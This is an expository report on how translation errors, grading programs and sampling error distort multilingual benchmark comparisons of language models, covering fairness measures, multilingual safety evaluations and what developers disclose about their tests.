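Translation errors can't lower a model's score on questions originally written in the language being tested. *MultiNRC* (Fabbri, Mares and colleagues, 2025) uses reasoning questions that native speakers wrote in French, Spanish and Chinese. People fluent in English translated some of them into English, so any translation errors would be in the English versions.

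Models still did better in English on mathematics that involves local knowledge, by about 10% on average. One French problem, for instance, requires understanding a *viager*, a sale in which the buyer pays the seller a monthly sum for life. On questions about customs and traditions, the two versions gave similar results.

The way the questions were chosen may have exaggerated English's lead. The team kept only questions that at least three of five strong models had failed in the original language, which selects for questions that are hard in that language, whether or not they are hard in English. However, the questions about customs went through the same filter and showed no such lead. Fabbri and colleagues suggest that models recall the facts needed for the mathematics problems more easily in English. Hupkes and Bogoychev had found the opposite for simple local facts, so the advantage of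 English may depend on what the model has to do with a fact.

Translated tests also offer some evidence of weakness in the models themselves. Several weaker models still did much worse in Swahili after MGSM was corrected. Models also did better on an Inuktitut exam once it was translated into English, so the Inuktitut text must have held information that the models couldn't use.

### Good translators tend to be good at other tasks

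Comparing translation quality with accuracy across languages doesn't show how much of a gap comes from translation and how much from the model. *Translation as a Scalable Proxy for Multilingual Evaluation* shows why. The quality of Phi-4's translations from English had a correlation of 0.94 with its scores on Belebele across 115 languages, and of 0.97 with its scores on a machine-translated version of HellaSwag across 30.

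These correlations may arise because a model that knows a language well can both translate it and answer questions in it. But flawed tests could also produce them. If the machine translations of HellaSwag are worst in low-resource languages, broken questions would lower scores in the same languages that Phi-4 translates badly. The measures of translation quality may also be less reliable in those languages. The paper acknowledges that its correlations don't establish a cause.

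The same problem arises when an evaluator rates a benchmark's translations and finds the lowest scores in the languages with the lowest ratings. The bad translations may have lowered the scores, or the model may be weakest in the languages that are hardest to translate into. Comparing sound and faulty questions within one language, as the regression by Thellmann and colleagues in effect does, helps separate these explanations. Changing the translation and rerunning the same model separates them better.

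Kang and colleagues report a correlation of 0.951 between how well models translate a language into English and how well they solve problems in it, but that figure is open to the same doubts. The jump in Swahili scores when GPT-4.1 supplied a translation is better evidence, because the model being tested, the language and the Swahili question all stayed the same.

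## When is an accuracy gap unfair to a language's speakers?

A claim that an accuracy gap is unfair can be about the model's ability in the language, the accuracy of the service people receive, or whether the test is comparable across languages. A faulty test mismeasures both the model and the service. A translation error inside a product harms users because they get a wrong answer, even if the model would have handled a good translation well.

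Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly in English. In another language, L, it answers 70% correctly with direct prompting and 82% when a product translates the questions into English first. If the questions are sound, the model's ability in L is 20 points below its ability in English, but users of the product face a gap of only 8 points.

The developer that trained the model is responsible for the 20-point weakness, and the company that runs the product is responsible for what its users get. If the company sent the questions to the model untranslated, its users would lose 20 points. The company could cut that loss to 8 points by adding a translation step, and a better translator might reduce it further.

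Suppose the test contains mistranslated questions, and correcting them raises the two scores in L to 75% and 85%. The test's makers were then responsible for 5 points of the 20-point gap and 3 points of the 8-point gap, and those points did not reflect lower accuracy for users.

People also disagree about whether a real gap is unfair. *How Linguistically Fair Are Multilingual Pre-Trained Language Models?* (Choudhury and Deshpande, 2021) describes several views. On an egalitarian view, every language has a right to equal accuracy, however few people speak it. On a libertarian view, a gap is acceptable if the technology benefits every language in some way. Others accept a gap if it reflects how much work people have put into building data for each language, but not if it comes from luck, such as Dutch being more like English than Japanese is.

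The distinction between work and luck makes less sense for individual speakers. A child who speaks Yoruba has no more control over how much Yoruba data researchers have labelled than over how much Yoruba resembles English. Choudhury and Deshpande apply these principles to languages rather than people. They acknowledge that usefulness would be the right measure for speakers, and that a predictive keyboard may help some of them more than a model that judges entailment well.

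### Measuring equality across languages

Researchers usually compare multilingual models by their average score, which can hide a very bad result in one language. Choudhury and Deshpande give an example from published results on labelling words by part of speech. XLM-R had the highest average of four models, 72.6, but scored only 15.9 in its worst language. MMTE averaged 72.3 and never scored below 43.1.

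They recommend choosing the model with the highest score in its worst language, a rule based on the work of the philosopher John Rawls. This is also the cautious choice for someone who wants the best weighted average but doesn't know how to weight the languages, because the average can't fall below the worst score, whatever the weights.

Another approach is to weight languages by their speakers. Blasi, Anastasopoulos and Neubig (2021), in *Systematic Inequalities in Language Technology Performance across the World's Languages*, calculate a global score in which each language's weight depends on its number of speakers, *n*:

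global score = sum over languages of (weight × utility), where weight = *n*^*τ* ÷ (sum of *n*^*τ* over all languages)

Utility is the model's performance divided by the best possible performance. If one language has 100 times as many speakers as another, it gets 100 times the weight when *τ* is 1, ten times the weight when *τ* is 0.5, and the same weight when *τ* is 0. The choice of *τ* changes which languages developers should improve next. Values near 1 favour widely spoken languages such as Mandarin, Hindi and Spanish. Intermediate values favour large but badly served languages such as Amharic and Yoruba, and values near 0 favour the languages of small communities, such as North Sami.

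Khanuja, Ruder and Talukdar (2022), in *Evaluating the Diversity, Equity and Inclusion of NLP Technology*, propose the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. For *k* languages with scores *x*, it is

Gini = (sum of |*xᵢ* − *xⱼ*| over all ordered pairs) ÷ (2 × *k*² × average score)

The Gini coefficient is 0 when all scores are equal and approaches 1 when a model works in only one of many languages. Khanuja and colleagues prefer it to the difference between the best and worst scores, which depends on the scale and is sensitive to outliers. They use it alongside the speaker-weighted score and a measure of how well a model runs on modest hardware, since people in poorer regions may not be able to run a large model.

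The table applies these measures to two invented models, A and B. Half of the product's users write in English, 40% in Hindi and 10% in Swahili. In 20 of the 100 Swahili questions, a translation error has made the recorded answer wrong. A gets 64 of the other 80 questions right, and B gets 60. On the 20 faulty questions, A answers the Swahili as written and never matches the recorded answer, while B guesses more and matches it six times. The last two columns assume that, after correction, each model is as accurate on these 20 questions as on the other 80.

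| | A, as tested | B, as tested | A, corrected | B, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English (%) | 92 | 80 | 92 | 80 |
| Hindi (%) | 88 | 78 | 88 | 78 |
| Swahili (%) | 64 | 66 | 80 | 75 |
| Best minus worst (lower is more equal) | 28 | 14 | 12 | 5 |
| Worst language (higher is better) | 64 | 66 | 80 | 75 |
| Average weighted by users (higher is better) | 87.6 | 77.8 | 89.2 | 78.7 |
| Gini coefficient (lower is more equal) | 0.077 | 0.042 | 0.031 | 0.014 |

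On the faulty test, B wins on every measure except the weighted average. Correcting the Swahili questions reverses the result for the worst-served language, because that measure depends entirely on one language's test. Choudhury and Deshpande advise checking languages with unusually high or low scores, and the reliability of their test sets, before applying any principle of fairness. The large differences between the best and worst languages on MultiLoKo need the same check.

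After the correction, A is better in all three languages, but B still has a smaller accuracy gap between its best and worst languages and a lower Gini coefficient. A company that chose by either measure would give every user a worse model. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026), a survey of fairness in speech systems, notes that measures of dispersion show how large a disparity is but not how to weigh it against overall performance.

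The weighted average has the opposite weakness, because it can hide a model's complete failure in a small language. Even if A failed every Swahili question, its weighted average would be 81.2, still above B's. The measure is useful for estimating how many answers will be right across all users.

The Gini coefficient also depends on the format of the test. Suppose a model can answer 80% of the questions in one language and 40% in another without guessing. The coefficient is 0.17. If each question has four options and the model guesses at random on the rest, it scores 85% and 55%, and the coefficient falls to 0.11. Guessing alone makes the model's performance look more equal across the two languages.

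### Is translation an acceptable route to equal service?

The strongest argument for translation is that some speakers currently have no better option. Zamir and colleagues sort languages by how much text a large web collection holds in each, and consider it infeasible to support a language directly if it has fewer than about five million words. Inuktitut is one of these languages, and translating its exam questions into English recovered part of the accuracy that models lost. For a speaker of language L in the first example, the choice is between 70% and 82% accuracy. Refusing to translate because 82% is still below 90% would make the service less equal. Translation also lets speakers benefit when a model improves in English, without waiting for someone to collect enough text in their language.

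The argument against is, first, that the 82% doesn't account for errors in translating the reply back into L. If that step ruins 5% of the correct replies, the service is right only about 78% of the time. Many users also can't catch translation errors. English is an official language in Malawi, but Zamir and colleagues report that fewer than 4% of people there speak it, so few could check the English version of their question.

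Translation can also remove local meaning. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (Gaikwad, 2026) lists slang, religious and political references, local euphemisms and language mixing among the things translation tends to lose. These losses could matter a lot to someone asking about a family dispute.

Cost and delay are less clear-cut. Translation adds two steps to a service, and the delay matters in a spoken conversation. But direct prompting can also cost more outside English, because tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, produce more tokens for the same sentence in many languages. *Equity with Efficiency* (2026) describes a measure of this called tokenizer parity, the number of tokens per sentence relative to English. At a parity of 3, a company that pays by the token would pay three times as much as in English to have the model read a question. Translating the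 question first would reduce that cost but add the cost of translation. Developers can reduce the inequality by choosing a tokenizer whose token counts differ less between languages. *Apertus* (2025) included a Gini coefficient of token costs among the measures used to choose its open model's tokenizer.

A more serious objection is that translation can become a reason not to improve the model. Users then depend on English and on whoever runs the translator, even when the model could feasibly support their language directly. Zamir and colleagues trained a small Gemma model further in Chichewa, one of Malawi's main languages, and its score on a human-translated exam rose from 45.4% to 53.6%. However, even this approach relied on translation, because a large part of the additional training text was English machine-translated into Chichewa. The exam was also translated from English, like the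 Inuktitut one.

Translation seems a fair way to serve speakers whose languages no model handles well, if the company checks the whole service with questions those speakers actually ask. It is much harder to defend as a permanent arrangement for a language like Chichewa, where further training can clearly help.

### Mistaking a false gap for a real one, or missing a real gap

A false gap can lead a company to leave a language out of a product that would have served its speakers well. If a scoring program rejects correct replies in L, direct prompting may look worse than translation, and the company may add a translation step that only introduces errors. A developer might also try to close the gap by training on translated data, which can raise scores on translated tests without improving the model on text originally written in L.

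False parity harms people who rely on the service. Someone might follow bad medical advice in Swahili because the company believed its model was as accurate in that language as in English. Developers also have less reason to collect data or improve a model in a language where its scores already look good.

False parity is probably harder to discover. Suspiciously low French scores led Peter and colleagues to inspect MGSM, but a high score rarely makes anyone reread the questions. Other tests could expose the mistake, but many languages have few of them. Uppadhyay and colleagues found that researchers test low-resource languages on only one to three kinds of task, compared with a median of 14 for the ten best-resourced languages. They also report that 36% of the languages in their survey appear in only one dataset, though their count, 48 of 219, is 22%.

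Automatic grading can add to the problem. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) reports that language models used as judges tend to give higher scores in lower-resource languages. A model could therefore write worse replies in Swahili than in English and get the same grade.

Whether it is worse to miss a real accuracy gap or to report a false one depends on the decision. Missing a real gap is more dangerous for a health service that people will use without checking its answers. If the alternative is no service at all, reporting a false gap could do more harm by keeping a useful product from people who need it.

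### When a mistranslated prompt looks like a safety difference

Safety tests often send a model harmful requests and count how often it responds safely. A bad translation can shift the result in either direction. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) warns that a translation model's own safety training may lead it to change the meaning of a harmful-looking request or refuse to translate it. If the translated request is milder than the original, the tested model may look safer in that language than it is.

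An international network of government institutes that test AI systems has studied this problem. It has published three joint exercises, and *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) found none later than July 2025. The multilingual exercise, from February 2025, tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B in ten languages, including Cantonese, Farsi, Kiswahili (Swahili) and Telugu. According to *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), the institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts using a mix of human and machine translation, and native speakers checked the translations. Human annotators then judged whether each reply was acceptable.

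The acceptable share averaged 85.1% for one model and 73.7% for the other. Other languages generally scored slightly below English, and all stayed within about 10 to 15% of it. The weakest results came from attempts to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. On privacy, however, English did worse than other languages, trailing the best one by about 8% for one model and 14% for the other.

When English and another language got different verdicts, more than 80% of the cases reflected real differences in the replies rather than annotators' subjective judgements. This supports the annotation, but it doesn't show that the model's safeguards differed, because a mistranslated prompt would also lead to a different reply.

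The institutes found several prompts that didn't test the same thing everywhere. One asked for help violating the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but the Cantonese annotator judged replies by Canadian law, under which that copyright expired in 2016. In a French test, a model that was supposed to avoid discussing space travel failed to decode a question about the Moon landing. Its wrong answer counted as acceptable, though the model had only misunderstood the task.

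The institutes also had a language model grade the replies. Its verdicts differed from the human verdicts on 18.9% of replies in Japanese and 15.0% in Telugu. These disagreement rates are as large as the differences between languages, so relying on the model's verdicts alone could have created or hidden a gap. The published rates use human verdicts, but most languages had few annotators, and Farsi had only one.

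Gaikwad's smaller test shows how hard it is to identify the cause of a difference. He gave Llama 3.1 8B 75 harmful prompts in English and in machine translations into five languages. An automatic classifier found no unsafe replies in English and 35 out of 375 (9.3%) in the other languages. He acknowledges that the test can't separate the effects of translation, classifier errors and model weaknesses. His significance test also treats the 375 replies as independent, though they come from the same 75 prompts. Gaikwad excluded another 25 prompts, which asked for copyrighted material such as song lyrics. The model could reproduce English lyrics but appeared safe in Yoruba only because it couldn't write fluent lyrics in that language.

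Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, tried to separate the causes statistically, using 1.9 million replies in ten languages. In simplified notation, their model is

probability of a safe reply = σ(*α* × [(*θ* + *δ*) − (*β* + *γ* + *τ*)])

Here *θ* is the tested model's general safety, and *δ* is its adjustment for the language. *β* is the difficulty of the prompt in English, and *γ* is the general difficulty of the language. *τ* is the extra difficulty of that prompt in that language (not the *τ* used for speaker weights). *α* measures how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones, and σ again gives a probability.

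Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in *τ*, but *τ* leaves out whatever makes a whole language harder. If all the Javanese prompts were equally bad translations, most of the effect would appear in *γ*, so translation could still have a large effect on gaps between languages.

The effect could be large for individual prompts. Native speakers found six severe mistranslations among the prompts with the most extreme values of *τ*, including one that turned hot-wiring a car into warming it. Explaining how to warm a car is safe, but a grader who judges the reply against the English prompt might count it as a failure.

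Of the 61 combinations of model and settings, 22 had their highest safety failure rate in English, including all 16 that used Grok models. Grok probably didn't look safer in other languages because it misunderstood the prompts, since a check found a comprehension failure rate of only 2.2%.

As with accuracy, a safety result for a model may not hold for the product built on it, because products often have separate filters for harmful requests. In its brief *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends testing the model and the deployed product separately to find out which one failed.

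Safety training can also be unfair when it reduces a model's helpfulness more in some languages than in others. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (Yoon, Park and Ritter, 2026) compared four models with versions whose safeguards had been removed, using harmless questions that sound dangerous. An automatic judge chose the more helpful reply. It generally chose the version without safeguards more often in the five other languages than in English, so safety training seemed to reduce helpfulness more in those languages. Qwen3 lost little helpfulness in some languages, but only because its safeguards often failed to activate, which left users less protected.

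Comparing two versions of a model on the same translated question removes much of the effect of translation and of the model's general weakness in the language, but not all of it. If a translation makes a harmless question sound more dangerous, only the version with safeguards is likely to refuse, and the translation error will look like a loss of accuracy caused by safety training.

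## How should a fair comparison across languages be built and reported?

A benchmark maker can translate one set of questions into every language or collect original questions in each, but scores on different questions are hard to compare.

### Parallel questions, original questions, or both

With parallel questions, an evaluator can find those a model answers correctly in English but misses in Swahili. If the translations are sound, those failures are good evidence of a weakness in Swahili. But they don't show whether the model can answer the questions Swahili speakers would ask.

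TyDi QA and INCLUDE avoid translation. TyDi QA collected questions directly in each of its languages, and INCLUDE uses local exams. Such tests can measure how well a model handles local material and compare models on it. They may also be closer to what local people value. In a survey cited by Lin and colleagues, scores on natively built tests correlated at 0.68 with local people's judgements, compared with 0.47 for translated tests.

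However, an evaluator can't measure the effect of translation by comparing an original test with a translated one. Qwen-max scored much higher on the Chinese part of INCLUDE than on the translated MMMLU. GLM-4.5, another Chinese model, scored 4.0 points lower on INCLUDE than on MMMLU, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. A single correction for translation wouldn't fit both models.

Some designs use both kinds of question and translate in both directions, as MultiLoKo does. This makes it possible to separate the effect of translation from the effect of language. Let *d* be the model's real advantage in English, and *t* the points it loses when it faces a translation. Then

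gap on questions first written in English = *d* + *t*

gap on questions first written in the other language = *d* − *t*

Half the sum of the two gaps is *d*, and half their difference is *t*. In the Spanish experiment by Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre, XLM-R scored 5.0 points lower in Spanish than in English on pairs first written in English, and 3.5 points higher in Spanish on pairs first written in Spanish. The gaps are therefore 5.0 and −3.5. That gives *d* = (5.0 − 3.5) ÷ 2 = 0.75 points and *t* = (5.0 + 3.5) ÷ 2 = 4.25 points, so translation accounts for most of the 5-point gap.

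The calculation assumes that translation lowers scores equally in both directions and that English has the same advantage on both sets of questions. The second assumption is doubtful for local knowledge, since a model may know English topics better whichever language the questions are in. A cheaper design is to measure the gap on a large parallel test and use a smaller set of original questions to check for weaknesses that the translated test misses.

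### How benchmark makers check translations

Singh and colleagues began Global-MMLU by translating the English questions into 41 languages with Google Translate. Paid professionals then reviewed and edited the Arabic, French, Hindi and Spanish translations, and community annotators did the same for 11 more. For another 10 languages, including Swahili and Yoruba, the team used OpenAI's professional translations. They kept Google's translations for the other 16.

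People edited only a small part of the test. Of the roughly 14,000 questions in each language, professionals edited an average of 789 (about 6%) and community annotators edited 362 (less than 3%). A language needed only 50 human-translated questions to count as community-translated. Most of the French and Hindi questions are therefore unedited machine translations, while professional translators produced the Swahili ones.

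Singh and colleagues also looked for questions that depend on cultural, regional or dialect knowledge. At least three annotators read each of 2,850 English questions, 50 from every subject, and labelled 28% of them culturally sensitive. Of the questions that required regional knowledge, 84.9% were about North America or Europe. They recommend reporting scores on culturally sensitive questions separately from scores on the rest.

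Separate scores are useful, but the sensitive questions and the rest differ in subject matter, which also affects the scores. Humanities questions make up 56% of the sensitive group and 10% of the rest. On the full set, models scored higher on the sensitive questions, apparently because they are better at the humanities than at science and medicine. On Global-MMLU Lite, a smaller version with 200 questions of each kind per language, they scored lower on the sensitive questions.

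The 14 models also changed rank more on the culturally sensitive questions, with an average of 5.7 rank changes per language against 3.4 on the others. But the team measured these changes against the ranking on all 2,850 questions, 72% of which are not culturally sensitive, so the ranking on the non-sensitive questions was bound to stay closer to the overall one.

MMLU-ProX has the same 11,829 questions in each of 29 languages. Two translators per language scored a sample of the translations, and text that scored below a threshold was retranslated. Checking a sample can catch a language whose translations are generally poor, but it will miss most isolated faults. If reviewers find no ruined questions in a random sample of 100, then at 95% confidence as many as 3% of all the questions could still be ruined, or about 350 in a test of this size.

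#### An automated pipeline

In *Recovered in Translation*, Yukhymenko, Alexandrov and Vechev (2026) translated four benchmarks into Eastern and Southern European languages, keeping each question together with its answer options. They used language models for nearly all of the checking.

Keeping them together matters on WinoGrande, where a model chooses which of two options fits a blank in a sentence. If the sentence contains an adjective with a feminine ending and only one option is a feminine noun, the grammar reveals the answer. The model then doesn't need the common sense the test is supposed to measure.

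The more thorough of their two main methods works in three steps:

1. A model produces several translations of the question and its options.
2. A judge model ranks the translations repeatedly, in a different order each time, because judges tend to favour certain positions in a list.
3. The judge sees all the translations again and corrects the best one.

With five translations, this takes 11 model calls per question. Some preference for the second position remained even after the team rotated the order.

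A Gemini model then compared the new MMLU translations with those in Global-MMLU. In Ukrainian, it chose the new version in 8,750 of 14,042 comparisons and the Global-MMLU version in 2,016. GPT-4o-mini produced the new translations, so Gemini wasn't judging its own output, but it may still be biased towards text written by another language model.

Small open models also scored higher on the new translations, by an average of 0.9 points on MMLU and 3.4 on WinoGrande. Yukhymenko and colleagues take this as further evidence of better quality, which it may be, although a higher score doesn't make a test more accurate. Removing grammatical clues from WinoGrande should lower scores, so something else must have raised them, perhaps clearer sentences. Models scored even higher on a Bulgarian WinoGrande translated by professionals, and the team concludes that some tests still need human translators.

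### Can uneven checking create a gap?

The difference in editing between professionals and community annotators on Global-MMLU is probably too small to matter. Professionals edited about 430 more questions per language, or 3% of the test. If each extra edit removed an error that lowered accuracy on the affected question by 7 points, roughly what Thellmann and colleagues estimated, overall scores would differ by 0.2 points.

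Whether a language has human or machine translations could matter more. Singh and colleagues compared the two on culturally sensitive questions. In French, models generally did better on the human translations, but in Yoruba, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did much better on the machine translations. These two models would therefore show a larger gap between French and Yoruba on human translations than on machine translations.

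Singh and colleagues think the models learned Yoruba mainly from machine-translated text, so the machine-translated questions were more like their training data. The human translators may also have made more mistakes, as XNLI's translators seem to have done in Urdu. The scores are not enough to tell these explanations apart, but Yoruba speakers could do so by checking both versions against the recorded answers.

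Light editing of machine translations may change scores little. Etori, Kanepajs and colleagues (2025) tested six models on 112 MMLU questions machine-translated into Latvian. Human editing raised the scores only slightly, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. But with so few questions, the study could easily have missed an effect of two or three points.

Improving the translations for only some languages can also distort a comparison. If a developer used the new pipeline's MMLU questions for Greek and older ones for Hindi, the Greek score might rise by about a point from the translation alone. It is safer to use the same procedure for every language and have speakers check a random sample of the same size in each, including English. If the budget doesn't allow this, the developer can at least report how many questions people checked in each language.

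### Screening questions for odd behaviour

Educational testing has a way to find suspect questions without reading them all, which is to check for differential item functioning. This occurs when equally able test-takers perform differently on the same question in two languages. Designers of translated school tests such as PISA look for it because a translation may make one question harder without affecting the others.

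Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, applied this method to language models. Their simplest statistical model is

probability of a correct answer = σ(*θ* − *b*)

Here *θ* is the ability of the language model tested, *b* is the difficulty of the question, and σ again gives a probability. Dhar and colleagues estimated the difficulties separately for each language from the answers of about 100 open models with fewer than 20 billion parameters.

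Question difficulties can't be compared directly across languages, since a question may look harder in Swahili only because the models are worse at Swahili. To put the difficulties on the same scale, the team used as anchors the quarter of questions whose difficulty rank varied least across languages. Suppose the anchors are on average 0.8 units harder in Swahili than in English, and another question is 2.3 units harder in Swahili. That question has an unexplained shift of 1.5 units, which would lower a model's chance of answering it correctly from 50% to 18%.

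| | MGSM | Global-MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 102 | 103 |
| Languages, including English | 11 | 7 |
| Questions per language | 250 | 400 |
| Agreement between languages on difficulty (1 = same order) | 0.54 | 0.51–0.66, by subject area |
| Questions with a significant shift from English, average (%) | 48.3 | 31.8 |
| Range over languages (%) | 34–63 | 21–69 |
| Average size of the shift (units of *b*) | 1.14 | 1.50 |

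Question difficulty carries over only moderately well between languages. On MGSM, the correlation in difficulty was 0.72 between German and Russian but only 0.19 between French and Telugu. Difficulty was more consistent across languages in science and medicine than in other subjects. Swahili had the most questions with shifted difficulty on Global-MMLU and tied with Telugu for the most on MGSM.

Dhar and colleagues attribute the shifts to translation and suggest retranslating or removing the affected questions. But many of these questions may be translated correctly. In each language, at least 34% of the tested MGSM questions shifted, or about 64 questions once the anchors are left out. Peter and colleagues changed only 45 of the French questions when they corrected the test. A correctly translated question can shift because models handle its topic or vocabulary less well in one language,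 and removing it would hide a real weakness.

The test may also flag too many questions because it treats each model as a separate test-taker, while many open models are probably variants of the same few base models and make similar mistakes. The team cites only the original MGSM, so some of the shifts may come from the mistranslations that Peter and colleagues later corrected.

The method can also miss problems. If poor translation makes every Swahili question harder by the same amount, the anchor questions get harder too, and no question stands out. Screening is therefore a good way to choose which questions speakers should read first, but it can't show how much of a gap comes from translation.

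#### Choosing a shorter test

Evaluators also use difficulty estimates to shorten tests. Dhar and colleagues used estimates from one language to pick half of the questions, then checked whether those questions ranked new models in another language the same way the full test did. The rank correlation was 0.95 on MGSM and 0.88 on Global-MMLU. A more complex statistical model, which also estimated guessing and how sharply each question separates strong models from weak ones, reached only 0.73 on Global-MMLU.

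Picking questions by the models' average accuracy worked as well as the simple statistical model. Even a good shortened test preserves only the ranking of models, so the evaluator still has to check that the accuracy gap is the same as on the full test.

### Sampling error and paired comparisons

A benchmark contains only some of the questions that its makers could have asked, and another selection would have produced a slightly different score. For an accuracy of *p* on *n* questions, the usual 95% margin of error is

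1.96 × √(*p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

At 95% accuracy on 250 questions, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.95 × 0.05 ÷ 250) = 0.027, or ±2.7 points. The table shows the margins for tests of different sizes when a model scores about 95% in both languages. The last column is calculated as if the two sets of questions were unrelated.

| Test | Questions per language | Margin for one score (points) | Margin for a gap (points) |
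|---|---|---|---|
| MGSM | 250 | 2.7 | 3.8 |
| Global-MMLU Lite | 400 | 2.1 | 3.0 |
| Belebele | 900 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| Global-MMLU | about 14,000 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

The formula works badly near 100%. For GPT-5's 99.6% in English on the corrected MGSM, it gives an interval that extends above 100%. The Wilson interval avoids this problem and runs from 97.8% to 99.9%.

On a parallel test, the evaluator can get a narrower margin by comparing the answers to each question. A question that the model gets right in both languages, or wrong in both, adds nothing to the gap. Only the questions with different results count. If *x* questions are right only in English and *y* only in Swahili, then

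gap = (*x* − *y*) ÷ *n*

margin = 1.96 × √(*x* + *y* − (*x* − *y*)² ÷ *n*) ÷ *n*

Suppose a model answers the same 250 questions in English and Swahili, getting 240 right in English and 230 in Swahili, a gap of 4 points. If the evaluator ignores the pairing, the margin of error is 4.1 points, so the gap could be zero. Now suppose the model answers 12 questions correctly only in English and 2 only in Swahili. Accounting for the pairing reduces the margin to 2.9 points and gives an interval of 1.1 to 6.9 points, which is reasonable evidence of a gap.

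Pairing can make the estimate much more precise. Lin and colleagues gave GPT-4o 209 questions in the original English and in English back-translated from Chinese. It answered 10 questions correctly only in the original and 4 only in the back-translation, so it scored 2.9 percentage points higher on the originals. The paired interval ran from −0.5 to 6.7 points. Without pairing, the interval would have been about twice as wide.

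Even a paired comparison is inconclusive when very few results differ between the languages. On the corrected MGSM, for example, GPT-5 made one mistake in English and four in Swahili, a difference that chance could easily produce.

A paired comparison also requires the two versions to contain the same questions. Lin and colleagues found two places in their sample of 228 where the Chinese MMMLU had an entirely different question from the English one. They noticed the mismatches because the recorded answers differed. This check would have missed mismatched questions with the same answer letter.

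Results averaged over several models or languages aren't independent, because one faulty question can affect all of them. Lin and colleagues accounted for this by repeatedly drawing whole questions at random, together with every model's answers to them. None of these methods corrects for translation errors. A larger test with the same share of ruined questions gives a more precise estimate of the gap, but doesn't remove the error that translation introduced.

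#### The instructions and the answer reader

The prompts and the program that reads the answers also have to work equally well in both versions. When Lin and colleagues tested their more natural Chinese questions, a bug printed every option's letter twice. An earlier draft reported that Chinese-built and English-centred models reacted differently to the rewriting, but this difference disappeared once the team fixed the bug. After the fix, the program could read only 34% of GLM-4.5's answers, apparently because the model had relied on the doubled letters.

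Unreadable answers can create or hide a gap. The program could read 86.4% of GPT-5.4 mini's answers in English and 82.5% in Chinese. Suppose the model was right on 80% of the readable answers in both languages. Leaving out the unreadable answers would give no gap, while counting them as wrong would give scores of 69.1% and 66.0%, a gap of 3.1 points. Either rule can be reasonable, but readers need to know which one the evaluator used. A low share of unreadable answers doesn't guarantee accurate scores, since a program can also read the wrong number, as happened with French on MGSM.

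### What developers publish

OpenAI used Azure's machine translations for GPT-4 but switched to professional human translators for its o1 models. It also published the human translations as MMMLU, which allowed Lin and colleagues to find the mismatched Chinese questions.

OpenAI used professional translations again for GPT-5. According to Slator's *ChatGPT5 Multilingual Performance*, the company called the model's language understanding "generally on par" with existing models, although the version without extended reasoning scored slightly below the older o3 in all 13 languages. Because all 13 tests are translations of the same questions, these lower scores are much weaker evidence of a small decline than lower scores on 13 separate tests would be.

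Anthropic currently publishes Global-MMLU results for four Claude models in 14 languages besides English. It states the reasoning setting and the share of questions it left out, but not the translation method, the test version or the uncertainty. In an earlier version of the page, Anthropic said that professional human translators had produced the questions and named the OpenAI repository that documented them.

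The missing details matter when score gaps are small. If Anthropic used the full Global-MMLU, ten of the 14 languages it tested use OpenAI's professional translations, while Arabic, French, Hindi and Spanish use mostly unedited Google Translate output. Comparing Claude's French and Swahili scores would then also mean comparing two translation methods.

Because Anthropic reports scores only relative to English, readers can't calculate the margin of error either. On the full test, the gap of about 0.7 points estimated earlier for Claude Fable 5.2 in Swahili would have a margin of 0.7 points without pairing. Anthropic could calculate a narrower margin by pairing the English and Swahili answers to each question.

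Anthropic excluded questions that safety classifiers blocked or that the model didn't answer, up to 1.7% of questions for any score. Fable scores only 0.8% lower in Swahili than in English, so if Anthropic excluded more questions in Swahili, counting them as wrong could double or triple the gap. Larger gaps are safer to interpret. Claude Haiku 5.5 scores 13% lower in Yoruba than in English, which neither sampling error nor the excluded questions could explain.

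### What to report

With the following details, readers could judge most of these problems for themselves:

- the language in which people first wrote the questions
- who translated them, or the name and version of the translation system, and how many questions people checked in each language
- the share of questions in each language, English included, whose recorded answer speakers reject, based on a random sample
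- how the program reads answers, how many it can't read in each language, and whether those count as wrong
- scores with direct prompting and after translation into English, with the instructions in the same language both times
- the number of questions and a 95% interval for the gap, from a paired comparison if the questions are parallel
- the exact version of the test, including any corrections, so that nobody compares a score on the original MGSM with one on the corrected version
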